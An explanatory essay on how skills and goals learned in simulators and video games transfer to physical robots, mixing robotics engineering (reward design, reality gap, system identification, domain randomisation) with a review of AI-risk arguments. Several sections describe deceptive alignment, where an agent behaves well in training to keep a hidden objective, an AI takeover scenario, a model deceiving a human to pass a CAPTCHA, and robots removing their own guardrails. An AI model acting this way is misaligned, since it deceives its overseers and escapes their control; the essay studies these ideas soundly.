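# How far skills and goals learned in simulated games transfer to robots in the physical world

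## What is a game-trained agent, and what could it take with it into a body?

A game-trained agent is a computer program that learned how to act in a virtual world. That world may be a physics simulation of a laboratory robot or a commercial video game, and the agent may be a small neural network that does one thing or a large model that can also write essays. Robot engineers like virtual training because practice on real machines is slow and sometimes dangerous. Learning algorithms often need millions of attempts, which can take years on a physical robot, whereas thousands of simulated copies can practise at once and faster than real time, as Quanta Magazine's *By Exploring Virtual Worlds, AI Learns in New Ways* explained in 2022. After training, the program has to work in a body, with motors and a camera, in surroundings that nobody programmed. How much of what it learned still works there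 is an engineering question. Writers on AI risk have also asked whether the program carries over anything that nobody meant to teach it, such as an aim or a habit.

### Learning to reach a ball

In *DAVIS*, Jin, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to walk up to a football and kick it into a goal. The robot's *policy* is the learned rule, here a neural network, that turns what the robot observes into what it does next. Fifty times a second, the policy takes in the latest depth image from a camera in the robot's head (a picture in which each pixel records a distance) and the last five readings of the robot's joints and balance. It then outputs 25 numbers, which set a target position for each joint. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs produce useful behaviour.

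What guides the adjustment is *reward*, a number that the training program computes at each step of the simulation. The football program gives reward for approaching the ball (with a weight of 3.0), for turning the head to follow it (3.0), for getting the ball moving (4.0) and for scoring (10.0), and it subtracts something for an unstable posture or sliding feet. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error on such a signal, in which behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. The quantity that the algorithm pushes up is the expected sum

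E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over many attempts, and γ is a discount, 0.99 in this case. At fifty steps a second, a goal scored five seconds from now counts for only about 8 per cent of its weight. An untrained robot, besides, never scores at all. Both facts help to explain why designers add rewards for the stages on the way.

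Each adjustment has, in simplified form, the shape

change in weights = α · A · ∇ log π(action | observation)

Here π(action | observation) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that action more probable. The step size α is small. The advantage, A, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The expectation comes from a second network, the *critic*, which only predicts future reward. Jin and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds of these updates, with 1,024 simulated robots training in parallel.

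A robot can also learn to reach the ball through *imitation learning*, which uses no reward. A person steers the robot to the ball many times, and the network learns to predict the person's action from each observation. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to video games, using 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games and extracting the players' actions automatically. Imitation can be combined with trial and error. The football robot, for example, earned extra reward for moving in a way that resembled recorded reference motions.

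In *self-play*, the robot competes for the ball against an opponent whose policy is a copy or an earlier version of its own. Neither side needs a teacher, since each improvement on one side makes the task harder for the other. The drawback is that the agent has only trained against opponents like itself.

### Reward stays in the simulator

To compute the reward, the training program needs data on where the ball is and whether a foot has touched it, which it can read from the simulator. No such program runs on a grass pitch. When Jin and colleagues moved their policy to the physical robot, they exported the network that turns observations into joint targets and left the reward and the critic behind. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) also transfers only the policy to the robot. During training, the critic has access to the simulator's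 full state, while the policy gets only what the robot's sensors will later supply. The football robot therefore receives no reward when it scores on grass, and its weights do not change.

It is therefore imprecise at best to say that such a robot is trying to get reward. Alex Turner made the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward, and he denies that reinforcement learning produces such agents by default. If an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, the update strengthens whatever the network was doing when the reward arrived, which was spotting, grasping and carrying rubbish. The update does not require the network to represent the reward itself, because reward enters the formula above through A, which is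 not part of π.

Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a predictive model. The football policy was trained with such a method, but many agents are not. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records a reply from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The reply looks most convincing for agents that plan. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a policy that predicts the consequences of its actions and scores them with a learned model of reward. Copying that agent into a robot would also copy its representation of reward. Turner also left open the case of language models, which are trained on a good deal of text about rewards before any reinforcement learning begins.

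The football policy may still have a goal, but that goal need not be reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix ends the designer wants for their own sake with means the designer believes will help achieve them. The football reward is a clear case, since its designers presumably care about getting the ball in the net, and approaching or watching the ball are means to that. Training on the sum of these rewards could produce a policy that steers towards the net, or equally one that steers towards the ball and happens to kick it the right way.

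### Simulators and video games

People use "game" for two different kinds of virtual world. One is the *simulator*, which in robotics means a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings would move. Its builders try to make it resemble a particular physical system. The simulator used to train the football policy, for example, models the Noetix E1 robot, including its 25 joints and the measured optics of its camera. The remaining differences between a simulator and the physical world are called the *reality gap*.

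A *video game* is a virtual world built for human players and isn't modelled on a robot. *GTAGym* (2026) turns missions from a Grand Theft Auto game into training tasks. The agent sees screenshots, and a program checks the state of the game to determine whether the agent succeeded. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, plays through keyboard and mouse. When an agent presses the key for "forward", the game's code moves the character's legs and keeps it upright. The agent can learn where to go and when, and perhaps how to plan a long errand, but it gets no practice in keeping a robot upright.

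According to *ComFree-Sim* (Borse, Xie and colleagues, 2026), programmers developed the older physics engines, including ODE, Bullet and PhysX, mainly for animation and games, and NVIDIA's Isaac simulators for robots run on PhysX. The football policy was trained in one of these simulators. *Unreal Robotics Lab* (2025) combines the Unreal game engine's rendering with MuJoCo, a physics engine made for robotics. Reinforcement learning researchers also tend to use the word "game" for almost anything with rules, a score and a restart.

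The engines share an ancestry but are not interchangeable. In 2015 Erez, Tassa and Todorov ran identical models in five engines, including their own, MuJoCo, for *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*. Most game engines tracked every rigid part separately and then imposed the joints as constraints, which the calculation can slightly violate, so a limb may drift from its socket. MuJoCo calculated with joint angles, so the limb could not come loose. Havok and PhysX also ignored Coriolis forces, which arise in rotating linkages such as arms and legs, to keep the simulation stable. On a simulated humanoid, MuJoCo ran 14,500 steps a second and ODE ran 9,100. With 27 capsules tumbling onto a floor, the kind of scene common in games, ODE ran 23,700 and MuJoCo 3,600. Engines have improved a great deal since, although *Unreal Robotics Lab* still listed the missing Coriolis forces among the faults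 of PhysX ten years later. Yet engineers do train working robots on PhysX. The effort put into matching a simulator to a machine separates it from a video game more than the origin of its code does.

### Three routes to a robot

The simplest way to use virtual training is to copy the policy, so that the same network, with the same weights, runs first in the simulator and then on the robot. *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (2026) put a football policy on a Unitree G1 humanoid *zero-shot*, meaning without further training on the robot. Copying works only if the virtual body has the same inputs and outputs as the physical one. This rules out nearly every video game, because a policy that outputs key presses has no outputs for a robot's joints.

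Engineers can get around that obstacle by taking a network trained elsewhere, fitting it with outputs for the robot, and continuing to train it on robot data. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading version, the *vision-language-action model*, which starts from a network trained on images and text and then learns to act from large collections of robot data. A network pretrained on video games could take the place of the image-and-text network. Magne and colleagues found that their pretraining raised success rates in unfamiliar games by up to 52 per cent, relative to models trained from scratch, but that result covers only transfer between games. Because training on robot data can overwrite what the network learned from games, a robot's competence afterwards is not by itself evidence that the games contributed anything.

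More recently, researchers have used general-purpose models of the kind behind chatbots to control robots, without changing the models' weights. A *harness*, the software around the model, passes it camera images, stores its notes and turns its output into commands. Dong and colleagues trace how such models came to control robots more directly. The models first chose among ready-made skills, then wrote short control programs, and in 2026 GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level commands themselves, completing some physical tasks, though unreliably and imprecisely. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these two models were trained on robot data, so it would be rash to attribute any skill they have at movement to games or text. The whole model is certainly carried over to the robot, including any habits it acquired while writing code or talking to people.

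Some projects combine these methods. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* starts with policies trained on real demonstrations, improves them by reinforcement learning in a simulator, and returns them to the robot.

### Skills, goals and tendencies

A *skill* is competence at a task, and we can test whether it transferred by measuring the same performance in simulation and on the robot. Jin and colleagues' robot scored from 85 per cent of its penalty kicks in simulation and from 87 of 147 (59 per cent) on grass, though the starting positions differed. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, the average error in kick direction grew from about 4 degrees in simulation to about 10 on the robot, while the error in ball speed grew from 8 per cent to 47. The speed error probably grew because the simulated ball was rigid, whereas a real ball squashes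 against the foot and flies off faster. Aim transferred far better than force, so even for one kick there may be no single answer to whether the skill transferred.

A retrained network should instead be compared with one trained on the same robot data but no games. Hardly anyone can make this comparison for a general-purpose model, because it requires training the model again without the games.

A *goal* is an outcome that the agent steers towards under varied conditions, by other means if the usual ones fail. Success in training cannot show which outcome that is, because many outcomes coincide there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in an arcade-style game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, then put the coin somewhere else. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand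 end, but it generally ignored the coin. It had kept its skill while pursuing an aim other than the intended one, a failure that researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. The critic did not reveal that aim either, because it had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the one the policy had learned.

Their definition of steering is statistical. It compares two probabilities of the path τ that the agent follows in the altered world: p_agt(τ), the probability if the agent is optimising some reward function, and p_dev(τ), the probability if it is a device with no aim. Behaviour counts as goal-directed when p_agt(τ) is larger on average, and one can then ask which reward function best explains it. This does not require examining the network's internals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly states that its definition requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to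 pursue it.

For a robot, the experimenter would have to make such a change twice. They would first move the net to one side in the simulator and note whether the policy steers towards the net, towards the ball or straight ahead. They would then move the net on the real pitch and see whether the robot does the same. The robot must still be able to walk and kick there, because a fall would not reveal what it was aiming for. Even a clear result would leave some doubt. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that researchers could not yet prove that the known examples involve a learned goal, and that in real settings a wrong goal may often look like incompetence.

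A *tendency* is a habit of response that appears across tasks with different goals. Finishing a task whatever the consequences would be one. Reward can also teach harmless tendencies. Jin and colleagues penalised their simulated robot for moving forward faster than about half a metre a second when it had lost sight of the ball, and a policy that slows down when it cannot see the ball has learned a little caution. To show that a tendency had carried over to a physical robot, an experimenter would keep the situation that triggers it the same and vary the task. For example, someone could step into the robot's path while it is fetching a ball, carrying a cup or sweeping. The experimenter would count how often the robot presses on, then compare the count with the same system's record in simulation and with that of a similar system that never had the training suspected of causing the tendency.

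The comparison is needed because a robot may also keep going through lack of skill. The football reward has no term for bystanders, and during the trials on grass a tether or a member of staff protected the robot, with an emergency stop as backup. If it had walked into somebody, the natural conclusion would be that nobody had taught it about people. Showing that an agent pursues a goal "at any cost" requires evidence that it registered the possible harm, for instance that it stops for a person when it has nothing to finish but carries on when it is about to score. A small control policy can seldom provide such evidence. A general-purpose model can provide more, because it can describe what its camera shows before it acts.

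## Which accounts of AI risk depend on this transfer, and what do they assume?

Robots rarely appear in the best-known arguments that an AI system could keep an unwanted goal after training. These arguments are about the broader change from the conditions in which a system learns to those in which people use it, and moving a policy from a simulator to a robot is one example. Robots have become prominent in this literature only recently, and the people who write about them worry mostly about things other than goals learned in games.

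### Goals that outlast training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for these accounts. The paper defines an *optimiser* as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is itself a search through possible settings of a network's weights, and it may produce a network that runs its own search. Nobody writes the objective for this inner search, even though programmers write the reward used in training. Training selects networks by their behaviour, so it could select a network with any objective that leads to good behaviour.

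Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things do equally well in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent that heads for red things will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. They also imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well, but when it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. Both cases are thought experiments, and the group was certain that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous optimisers.

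Games have a definite job in the argument. Go and chess have far too many positions for a stock of ready-made responses, so programmers gave the strongest players an explicit search through possible moves. A plain network that learned to play chess well would plausibly have to develop something like that search for itself. Hubinger and colleagues generalise the point with a toy model. Suppose that training can spend a total effort P, that the world presents N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy, and that it costs f(x) to build a network able to do an amount x of searching on the spot. The effort that bears on each situation is then

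(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training effort spent on ready-made responses is divided among all N situations, whereas an ability to search helps fully in each one. The best amount of search, x, is the point at which one more unit of search would take N units of training. If each unit of search takes more training than the last, more varied training favours more search. If the model is right, engineers who vary a simulation so that a robot will cope with the real world may also be making an inner search more likely.

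The same theory gives reasons to doubt that a small control policy would contain such a search. Time pressure and limited memory or computing capacity both favour ready-made responses. The football policy faces both constraints, since it makes fifty decisions a second and has a very short memory. A large model that can write notes to itself is much more likely to contain such a search.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which an agent behaves well during training in order to keep a different objective. They imagine an agent on a small grid that is rewarded for reaching corner A but whose own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. There are five rounds, and training stops after the second. If the agent goes straight to B, training changes its objective and it gets there only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective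 and can reach B in the other three. To reason this way, an agent needs an objective that spans several rounds, an understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that training will end. Training does end for a policy copied from a simulator to a robot, and the switch from rendered images to a camera would be an obvious sign of it. But a joint controller is unlikely to have an objective that spans several rounds or to understand what training selects for.

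Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) comes closest to a claim about games and the physical world. One route he considers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, is training a reinforcement learning agent in a complex simulated 3D world. He suggests that such an agent might transfer its attitudes towards simulated objects to their real counterparts, much as a person pulled out of a simulation would presumably still want good food and company. He also suggests that agents trained against one another might keep a goal of outcompeting each other when they operate on a far larger scale.

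Ngo calls this kind of reasoning speculative, and he didn't apply it to the famous game-playing systems of the time. He thought AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, were probably competent without understanding what they were competent at. An agent with goals of its own would, to some degree, understand itself as part of the world, consider long plans, choose among them by their outcomes, give weight to distant effects, work as a unified whole and adapt when circumstances change. He also doubted that competition has predictable effects, since it helped to produce altruism in humans.

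He made a more damaging concession in replies to readers, where he said he would give up on putting a cup on a table if he had to bring about world peace first. His goal had a tacit context, and he saw no reason why an AI's goals couldn't have one too. If they do, a goal learned in a small world might apply only there.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which Ngo wrote later with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, no longer uses a simulated world as the main setting. It assumes a large pretrained model that developers fine-tune on computer-based tasks using human feedback. Games appear only as evidence and as toy examples. A central piece of evidence that goals generalise is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English and then also followed them in French. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann expect goals to generalise in a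 similar way to longer periods and more ambitious tasks. They outline how AI could gain power by persuading people, making decisions delegated to it and designing new weapons. At one point they do discuss simulation, suggesting that a model might recognise a simulated environment and use this to judge which misbehaviour its trainers will penalise.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Ajeya Cotra, 2022) describes a hypothetical company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on software development, novel-writing, forecasting, game play and much else. Winning games is one source of reward among many. The training takes place in a "lab setting" without direct access to the outside world. Magma then has many copies of Alex work through the internet to automate scientific research. Alex has no body, although robotics is among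 the fields it is supposed to advance.

Cotra concludes that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models they can, this style of training is enough to produce a model able to do frontier science, and developers take only obvious precautions. She adopts the first and third assumptions to see what would follow, without claiming they are true. She also doesn't mainly expect such a sharp division between laboratory and release.

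Magma continues to reward Alex, the AI in Cotra's argument, after release, so one motive for a takeover is to seize control of the rewards. A robot running a copied policy, such as the football robot, gets no reward on a real pitch, so it no longer has that motive. But Cotra also argues that long-term control would serve almost any other aim Alex might have.

### Robots enter the argument

In April 2026 Benjamin Alt, a roboticist at the University of Bremen, gave a talk on what could go wrong when general AI acts through machines. His summary, *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*, lists five scenarios: asymmetric autonomous violence, AI-assisted development of bioweapons, self-replicating machines capturing infrastructure, AI-enabled coups, and emotional manipulation by machines with bodies. None of these requires a machine to have learned anything in a game. Violence, bioweapons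 and coups most naturally start with a person who intends harm, while self-replicating machines would need either an aim of their own or a reckless owner.

The scenarios are prompts for research more than forecasts. Alt thinks a lack of empirical evidence holds the subject back. Safe AI Germany (SAIGE) hosted the talk, and its announcement included a proposal to test physical AI on real hardware to find out which threats are near, which are distant and which nobody has thought of.

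In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson expect the gravest risks to come from frontier models combined with general-purpose hardware such as humanoid robots. On that view, the danger lies much more in retrained networks and general-purpose models with a harness than in small policies copied from a simulator. Investors have also favored general-purpose models. PAISI's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) reports more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build large general-purpose models for robots and, as far as PAISI knows, almost no dedicated funding for the safety of those models.

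### Five premises

If we put the agent imagined by Hubinger, Ngo or Cotra into a robot, we get an accidental version of the risk, in which nobody intends any harm. It needs five things to be true:

1. The skills that the agent learned in the virtual world work in the body.
2. The agent itself holds a goal, and isn't merely good at a task that its designers chose.
3. The goal persists when the surroundings change.
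4. Pursuing the goal in the new surroundings causes harm.
5. The agent can do the harm before anyone stops it.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises tend to be true or false together, so estimating each one separately and multiplying the results will probably give too low a number. For example, Ngo expects a more intelligent system to acquire the components of agency more easily, and such a system would presumably also control its body better and be harder to stop.

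The theoretical papers show that a robot could pass every test in its simulator and still have an unwanted goal, just as the agent that heads for red things passes every test in mazes with red doors. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such a goal and whether it would survive the move from a simulator to, say, a hospital corridor, because arguments about the nature of optimisation cannot answer either question.

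Disagreement over whether an agent has a goal is partly about what the word "goal" means. Hubinger and colleagues require the system to represent an objective explicitly. Ngo objects that it is hard to say what is explicitly represented even in a human brain. Langosco and colleagues proposed a statistical test based only on behaviour, so a robot could have a goal by one of these standards but not the other.

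A robot could also hurt someone without having any goal. A policy that has learned to strike anything of a certain shape might do so out of something like habit. An agent with a goal is harder to stop because it may find another way when somebody blocks the first. That difference separates these accounts from ordinary worries about faulty machinery.

Most goals that an agent could carry over from a game would be useless or absurd in a kitchen rather than dangerous. To explain how a harmless-seeming goal could lead to harm, writers rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis, which holds that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. The thesis is much weaker for small goals. As *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* concedes, a machine that fetches coffee needs to survive only until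 the errand is done. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether an agent's goals grow in scope when it moves from a game to the larger physical world. The main argument that they would is an analogy with people, who pursue worldwide ambitions although evolution never selected them for it. The analogy shows that goals can grow in this way, but it draws on a single species with a very different kind of training.

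Goals involving fighting are an exception because they can be dangerous without becoming broader. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes goals that people specified badly from goals that an agent learned wrongly despite a good specification. This distinction is less clear in war games, because the designers reward destroying enemy units, and an agent that adopts this goal has learned what they intended. Whether the agent would then be dangerous in a robot depends on what, if anything, it identifies as an enemy unit in camera images of a street. An agent trained on enemies shown as coloured symbols seen from above may well identify nothing there as an enemy.

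### Training a machine to fight

In the deliberate version, people train a machine to attack because they want one that can. This version needs only the first and last of the five premises, that the skills work in the physical body and that nobody stops the machine in time. The machine does not need a goal of its own, because the people who send it can supply one. If a drone follows a target because its operator selected it, it does not matter whether the drone's network represents an objective or how that objective would generalise. This version also does not have to explain why harm would occur, since people intend it.

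Misuse also changes who has to stop the robot. The owner of a warehouse robot that goes wrong wants to stop it and has the off switch. But when someone uses a robot as a weapon, its owner protects it, so the victims or the police have to stop it, and even a perfectly reliable off switch doesn't help them.

*Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of risks and policy, lists physical harm from malicious use first. It finds that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles in the United States, the European Union and Britain leave critical gaps. Alt and colleagues are more worried about armies. Coups have always needed soldiers' cooperation, and they argue that sufficient automation would cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few at the top. Bengio and colleagues add that some operators might knowingly release a self-preserving system for profit, out of malice, or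 because they want AI to replace humanity.

In the deliberate version, where someone builds a robot to fight, games and simulators matter only as a cheap place to practise. Whether tactics learned there work on real machines is an empirical question, and a hand-programmed weapon would raise most of the same concerns. The assumptions about goals become relevant again if the robot chooses its own targets or turns against the people who built it. Many people perhaps have this mixed case in mind when they picture a game-trained robot running amok, but it has to meet all the conditions of the accidental version. The robot's having been built to fight shows only that it would be dangerous if it ran amok.

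### Does a body add danger?

One objection is that robots are beside the point. In Cotra's scenario, the AI, Alex, takes over the world without a robot body, and the threat models of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann work through persuasion and hacking. They mention an early version of GPT-4 that got past a CAPTCHA by telling a human helper that it had a visual impairment. If software can get people to act for it that easily, giving it a robot body changes little. Alt and colleagues discuss a stronger form of the objection, in which superintelligent language models will solve robotics. Robots would then be a result of losing control, and studying today's robots would tell us little about the cause.

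Their answer is that robotics consists of many abilities rather than a single problem, and that people can still make choices while models acquire those abilities through deployment and training in real settings. A further answer, which seems stronger, is that people who do physical work for an AI system can refuse, at least when they understand what they are helping with. Software also depends on people to run power stations and repair data centres, so a system that disposed of humanity would soon fail unless machines could do that work. Millions of capable robots would change both facts, particularly if they could build and maintain one another, but a single humanoid in a laboratory does not. On this view, the danger grows with the number of machines and with how much of the economy they can run, and the objection is about right for the robots of 2026.

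Another objection is that bodies make AI easier to contain. A robot is in one place, costs money and needs recharging, whereas software can copy itself across a network in minutes. Engineers can also build barriers that don't depend on the AI's judgement. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and a physical emergency brake. Bengio and colleagues list narrowing an AI's scope of action as one way to reduce its potential impact. According to Alt and colleagues, current safety standards already keep most robots whose job involves contact behind fences or similar equipment.

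A robot behind a fence can't help an old man out of a chair, but outside the fence, halting it is not always safe. A drone that stops its motors falls on whatever is underneath, and a robot that freezes while lifting a patient or holding a pan of hot oil can cause a different accident from the one it was meant to avoid. The safe response depends on the situation, and the robot has to work it out in real time, often with the same model whose failure caused the trouble. Keep-out zones don't prevent every kind of harm either. Existing standards deal with immediate harm on impact, but a robot can also cause harm without touching anyone, as in Alt and colleagues' example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler.

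Irreversibility is a matter of degree. A programmer can often test a software agent's action on a copy of the system, hold it for approval, or undo it afterwards. A falling load can't be paused for approval, and a simulation can only estimate how it will fall. But some software failures, such as leaking a secret, can't be undone either. Most failures of a single robot are local, such as an injury or a crash, though robots that share the same weights may make the same mistake in many places. Switching off a whole fleet could require visits to warehouses, hospitals and private homes. A permanent network connection would avoid the visits, but it would give intruders a way in and raise privacy problems.

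Alt and colleagues also suggest that a robot with access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails. An owner could deliberately remove the brake with a screwdriver, but for the robot to do so without a person intending it, it would need considerable dexterity, some knowledge of how it is built, and an aim that the guardrails obstruct. This accidental case therefore depends on the premises about goals as well as the premise about skill.

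## How does a policy trained in a simulator come to work on hardware?

Whether skills learned in a simulator work on a physical robot depends on the reality gap. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes two general ways to deal with it. Engineers can make the simulator resemble the robot more closely, or they can accept its faults and train a policy that tolerates them. The first approach is laborious and often impossible, while the second can reduce performance. Most projects do some of both.

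### What simulators get wrong

Contact is probably the hardest part to simulate. A robot hand can move a block only by touching it, and OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) points out that researchers have no widely accepted model of contact. OpenAI's robot hand had soft rubber fingertips, and tendons pulled its fingers. The physics engine, MuJoCo, treated every part as rigid, so it couldn't represent the rubber squashing or the tendons stretching. Friction is also hard to measure, and it changes as parts wear.

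Motors are nearly as hard to simulate. A policy usually outputs a target position for each joint, but the motor reaches it late and inexactly because control software, gears and springs lie between the command and the joint. Hwangbo and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, whose motors drive the joints through springs. An earlier attempt to model these motors from first principles needed nearly a hundred parameters.

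Delay is easy to overlook. One engineer at OpenAI consistently got better results than his colleagues from the same policy because his faster laptop hid a timing bug.

Real sensors also respond to things they aren't meant to measure. The touch sensors in the fingertips of OpenAI's robot hand record the pressure of a fluid, which varies with temperature and weather as well as grip. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) left out these sensors, which would have made the transfer worse, and gave the policy only readings that they could imitate in simulation.

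Simulated images also look different from real ones. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a network to estimate a cube's orientation from camera images. When they rendered the training images without random variation, the error was about 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. When they randomly varied the lighting, materials and camera positions, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on simulated images and fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

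### How small errors add up

If a robot's foot lands a few millimetres from where it would have in simulation, that step is barely affected. But the next step starts from the wrong place, and the error grows with each step. The robot may soon be in a position that never came up in training.

A standard theorem in reinforcement learning, the *simulation lemma*, limits the damage. Suppose that the simulator and the world give the same rewards, always between 0 and R. Suppose also that, for every situation and action, their probabilities for what happens next differ by at most d in *total variation*, which is the largest disagreement about the probability of any event. Then a policy's value, its expected discounted sum of rewards, differs between simulator and world by at most

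γ·R·d / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount. The proof adds up the errors of single steps, as *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) sets out. One can picture the simulator and the world running side by side and parting company at each step with a probability of at most d. Parting can cost no more than everything the policy could still have earned, which is R/(1 − γ). Adding up this possible loss over all the steps, with the discount, brings in the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

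If R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the discount used for the football robot, no policy can earn more than 100. With d = 0.001, a policy could lose up to 9.9 on hardware, which is tolerable. With d = 0.01, it could lose up to 99, so a policy with a perfect score in simulation is guaranteed a score of only 1 on the robot. At fifty decisions a second, d = 0.01 allows the simulator and the world to diverge about once every two seconds. Many engineers would be delighted with a simulator that accurate, but the lemma guarantees almost nothing about how well a policy trained in it will perform on the robot.

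Some of this pessimism comes from the proof, which counts a new parting at every step even though two worlds that have parted cannot part again. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) treats the compounding of probabilities separately and obtains a tight bound, which grows more slowly than d. Counting each parting once reduces the possible loss in the second example from 99 to about 50. That is still a poor guarantee, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* concludes that further improvement has to come from how people build simulators, since the proof leaves little room for it.

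Working robots do much better than the worst case, for three reasons. First, total variation measures how often two worlds differ, not by how much. If both are deterministic and a foot lands one millimetre apart in the two, d is 1, the largest possible value, even though the difference is inconsequential. Second, the lemma assumes that the two worlds never come back together after they diverge, whereas a walking policy takes new readings a fraction of a second later and can correct its course. Third, the error need not be small everywhere. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma with the error averaged over the situations that the policy reaches in the simulator, so a simulator for walking can model somersaults badly without loosening the bound.

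Training steers the policy towards situations that earn reward, including any where the simulator's errors make reward easier to earn. If the simulated floor lets feet slide too easily, a policy may learn to skate, and it will then spend all its time in situations that the engineers modelled wrongly. The worst case, in which one small error loses all future reward, is also realistic for some tasks, such as those where a robot hand can drop a block.

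### Making the simulator more accurate

In *system identification*, engineers send the same commands to the robot and to its simulated counterpart, record both motions and adjust the simulator until the motions match. When Akkaya and colleagues did this with the robot hand, they found a mismatch that they could not fix by adjusting the simulator's existing settings. In the real hand's fingers, as in human ones, the middle segment bends before the tip, but in the simulator the two joints moved together. The team had to add a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger before they could usefully tune the simulator's settings.

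Fitting a model's parameters works only when the model has the right form, and nobody knew the right form for ANYmal's motors. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore trained a small network on data from the robot. They moved its feet in waves of varying height and speed, on and off the ground, and pushed the robot by hand while it moved. They collected over a million measurements in less than four minutes because they recorded from twelve identical motors at once. The network learned to predict the torque, or turning force, at a joint from the joint's speed and its distance from the commanded position, at that moment and at two earlier moments within the previous fiftieth of a second. In the simulator, the network converted the policy's commands into torques, and ordinary physics calculations determined how the legs moved.

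The network's torque predictions were off by an average of 0.97 newton-metres on data from the robot's later walking, compared with 5.74 for a model of an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly.

For this robot, the way the motors were modelled in simulation determined whether it walked or fell. The team trained two policies without the learned motor model, keeping the training procedure the same. One used an ideal motor, and the other used a conventional motor model that the team had tuned for more than a week. On the robot, neither policy took a single step without falling. The policy trained with the learned motor model, which needed only four minutes of data from the real robot, followed speed commands with an average error of 2.2 per cent, about one percentage point more than in simulation.

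The method requires access to the robot to collect data, and more data for each new type of motor. Hwangbo and colleagues also trained the policy on 30 slightly different simulated ANYmals, because they expected errors of up to 20 per cent in their figures for the weight and balance of the robot's parts. The design drawings left out cables and electronics.

### Training in many simulators at once

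Training on 30 robots is a modest case of *domain randomisation*, in which the training program varies the simulator's physics and images so that the policy has to cope with all the variants. Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest expected return in one simulator. Domain randomisation looks for the policy π that maximises

E over λ from P [ E( r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … given π and λ ) ]

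Here λ is a list of the simulator's settings, and P is the distribution from which the program draws a new list for each attempt. For the robot hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues multiplied the measured values by random factors, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 for masses, 0.7 to 1.3 for surface friction, and 0.3 to 3 for joint damping. They also applied small random forces to the block to account for effects they had not modeled.

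Engineers hope the real robot will behave enough like some of the simulated ones for the same policy to control it, so no single simulator has to be right. That depends on which settings they choose to vary. The ranges OpenAI used for a block also worked for an eight-sided prism, but a policy for a sphere achieved only a few successful turns in a row, perhaps because OpenAI had not varied the settings that govern rolling.

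Training in randomised simulations rewards a policy for its average performance across them, and it can score well by being careful everywhere. If the floor might be ice or rubber and the policy cannot tell which, it does best to walk as if on ice. Randomisation also makes training take longer. According to OpenAI, a simulated hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn a block in a fixed simulator, and about 100 years to do as well with everything randomised.

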